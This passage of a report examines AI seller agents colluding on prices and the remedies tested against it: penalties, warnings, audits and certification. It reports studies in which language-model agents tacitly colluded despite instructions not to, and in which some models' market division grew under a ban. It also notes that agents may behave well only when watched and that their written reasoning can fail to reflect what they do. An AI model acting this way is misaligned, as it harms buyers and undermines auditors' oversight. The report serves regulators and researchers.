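A platform that takes a percentage of sales may not want to do any of this, because lower prices reduce its income from each shopper and it has to attract more shoppers to make up for the loss. Under the second rule, every 1% rise in consumer surplus would have to bring in about 2% more shoppers if the products are clearly different, or 0.3% more if they are close substitutes. This rule also favours whichever seller already holds the display, so a new shop with slightly lower costs might not be able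 to win it.

### Could buyers' agents do the steering?

A shopping agent that compares every shop and buys from the cheapest applies the simpler rule on its own. It may also restrict choice less, because it can look for the cheapest printer that meets its user's needs.

The second rule is harder to justify for a single shopper. Suppose Wren has cut a printer to $189 and Heron now offers it for $182. With a $10 cushion, the agent should stay with Wren, although this costs its user $7 more. The rule makes price cuts pay off for sellers, which mostly benefits future shoppers. A school that buys printers every year could reasonably follow such a rule. So could a company whose assistant serves millions of people, but it would have to explain to current users why they were paying more than necessary.

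Agents may also choose badly. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) found, in a simulation based on measured biases of language models, that platforms can exploit an agent's preference for certain positions in a list while sellers exploit its preference for certain descriptions. Together, the two did more than twice the harm expected if their effects were independent. If most shoppers used such agents, a high place in the list could be worth more to Heron than a low price.

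However, *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that systematic mistakes in agents' choices can change how demand responds to price, and can leave consumers better off even after the losses from those mistakes. An agent that gave price slightly too much weight would presumably have this effect, because sellers would gain more from undercutting each other.

Research on AI buyers doesn't yet show whether they make collusion harder. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) tests a model that shops between two sellers with complicated fees, but it calculates the sellers' side instead of using learning agents. An experiment to find out would need to put buyer and seller agents in the same market and vary how many sellers each buyer checks.

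### Fines for sellers that divide the market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested automatic penalties in their two-product market. Before the first round, they published a "governance graph", a file that listed each seller's possible standings (active, warned, fined or suspended) and what would move a seller from one to another. Every round, a conventional program checked the sellers' quantities against fixed limits on how far they could specialise and how concentrated each product's market could become. Fines took 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Every round, each seller received a notice that gave its standing and explained how to improve it.

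Severe market division fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%, and strong or severe division fell from 71% to 24%. Division fell in all six combinations of models, including those that paired models from different companies.

The penalties follow the rule that the chance of a penalty times its size should be at least the gain from colluding. In Lin's version of this market, a seller earns $1,800 a round by dividing the products, which is $356 more than it earns by competing. A 35% fine on $1,800 is $630, which deters division if the seller sees at least a 57% chance of paying it. If the fine is the whole $1,800, a 20% chance is enough.

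The system had to intervene in 81 of the 90 runs. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and suspended sellers 12 times. Profits fell by about 16%, but that drop includes the fines, so it doesn't show how much buyers gained.

The experiment's measure of success is also a problem, because the researchers graded collusion with the same two measures that the program penalised, specialisation and concentration. Sellers that had only learned to stay within the limits would look competitive, whatever happened to prices. A real operator would also struggle to set the limits, since a shop may specialise in printers just because it is good at selling them.

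### A hidden penalty and an extra seller

Using DeepSeek-V3.1, Garra tried three measures against high prices in the two-seller market from Fish's experiment. The first was a warning in the sellers' instructions that someone was monitoring the market.

The second was a penalty based on expected damages. The assumed chance of detection rose as the average price moved further above the competitive level. The system multiplied this chance by each seller's accumulated past overcharging and subtracted the result from that seller's profit. Nobody told the sellers about the penalty. They saw only that high prices earned them less, and their notes gave no clear sign that they had worked out why.

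The third measure added a seller that picked random prices around the old competitive level of $1.47. Garra ran each version seven times with each of Fish's two wordings. The index in the table is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Measure | Price, first wording | Index, first wording | Runs above competitive price | Price, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 | $1.40 |
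| Warning | $1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 | $1.45 |
| Hidden penalty | $1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 | $1.43 |
| Random third seller | $1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 | $1.29 |

Adding the third seller had the largest effect, even after accounting for the competitive price, which its entry lowered to about $1.38. But an extra seller would lower prices in most markets, whether or not the others were colluding. Someone would also have to fund a shop that sets its prices at random.

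The hidden penalty doesn't change the market's structure, but Garra calculated it from the exact competitive and monopoly prices, which no marketplace operator knows for real products. An operator that set its estimate of the competitive price too low would punish sellers for covering their costs. The ranking of the measures is tentative because it is based on seven runs per version and only one model.

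### Telling agents not to collude

The easiest measure is to add a line to the agent's instructions, but it hasn't worked reliably. Garra's warning cut the index by more than half but left most runs above the competitive price. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave sellers a written ban on collusion with no penalties for breaking it, severe market division fell from 50% to 44%, a change too small and uneven to count as an improvement.

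*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents in a pricing market still tended to collude tacitly when told not to. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to an instruction to avoid collusion.

However, a model that responds to an instruction may not obey it. GPT-5 Mini was also one of Bracale Syrnikov's models, and its market division there got worse under the written ban, rising from 2.9 to 3.6 on a scale that ends at 4. A firm can't assume that the instruction has worked without checking what its agent does.

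### Screens, logs and audits

Authorities already use statistical screens to search for cartels. Idowu and colleagues describe electricity regulators that look for unusually similar prices or capacity withheld at the same time, and procurement screens that look for bidders who take turns winning. Structured catalogues should make such screens easier to run, because an authority's agent can read the catalogues as easily as Finch's can.

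Screens are more useful for choosing markets to investigate than for proving collusion. Shops that ask the same language model for a price may charge the same amount without coordinating, and in a new market nobody knows what competitive prices would be.

Auditors can test software more thoroughly than they can test people. They can restore a seller's agent to its state in an earlier week, simulate a price cut by a rival and see whether the agent retaliates. They can also remove the message channel and see whether prices fall. These tests require the seller to keep logs of messages, prices, calls to other software and anything the agent wrote to its memory, as well as a copy of the model version it was using. Idowu and colleagues recommend doing some audits at random, since agents may learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

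If a marketplace logged every seller's private offers for auditors, it would create the pooled database of design C. It would be safer for each seller to keep its own logs, or for someone with no role in pricing or running the market to hold them.

Auditors can't rely on an agent's written reasoning. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found across nine models that some reasoned faithfully while colluding and others didn't.

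*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that agents should pass behavioural tests before they make market decisions, and that firms should have to show that their agents don't undermine competition. These requirements would catch problems before buyers paid higher prices, but they could be a heavy burden for a small shop. Testing the underlying model once wouldn't be enough, because Bichler and colleagues found that outcomes depend on how a seller deploys the model, including which price history it sees and how often it acts. A useful certificate would have to cover the whole pricing product, and the vendor would need to renew it after major updates.

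### Advice to firms and rewards for reporting

The CMA advises firms to check the data and methods behind their pricing software, including software they buy from others. For language models, it suggests testing how the wording of instructions affects the results, and adding explicit constraints against collusion. The testing has good support, since a change of wording raised Garra's average price from $1.40 to $1.73. Explicit constraints have worked unevenly, so they are sensible only alongside testing.

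The CMA also says it is screening markets for algorithmic collusion. It offers up to £250,000 to people who report illegal cartels, and leniency to firms that report sharing data through an algorithm. Rewards and leniency can break up a scheme that somebody knows about, such as a vendor promising landlords their competitors' data. They do much less about agents whose messages nobody reads. If sellers have only matched public prices, there may be no offence to report.

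A marketplace could offer the software itself a similar incentive. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Banerjee to guarantee the revenue of the first seller that cuts its price, but only if its rivals retaliate. In theory, every seller rushes to cut first, nobody retaliates and the guarantee never costs anything. But agents might learn to take turns colluding and defecting to collect the money.

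### Coordination on public prices alone

The main objection to protocol rules is that agents can keep prices high without using the protocol to communicate. Calvano's Q-learners and the language models in Fish's and Lee's experiments received little more than market data, and many still priced well above the competitive level. A ban on future prices, free text or pooled discounts would not have affected those results. Hiding public prices might have, but buyers need those prices to compare shops.

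Rules on message fields should therefore help most where sellers can't coordinate just by watching prices. Airlines, for example, had thousands of routes to bargain over, and suppliers of printers to schools agree their discounts in private. In ordinary online retail, where prices are already public, measures that make price cuts more profitable are more likely to work, such as steering, new sellers and shopping agents that actually compare offers. These measures depend much more on marketplaces, assistant companies and competition authorities than on the people who write the specification.
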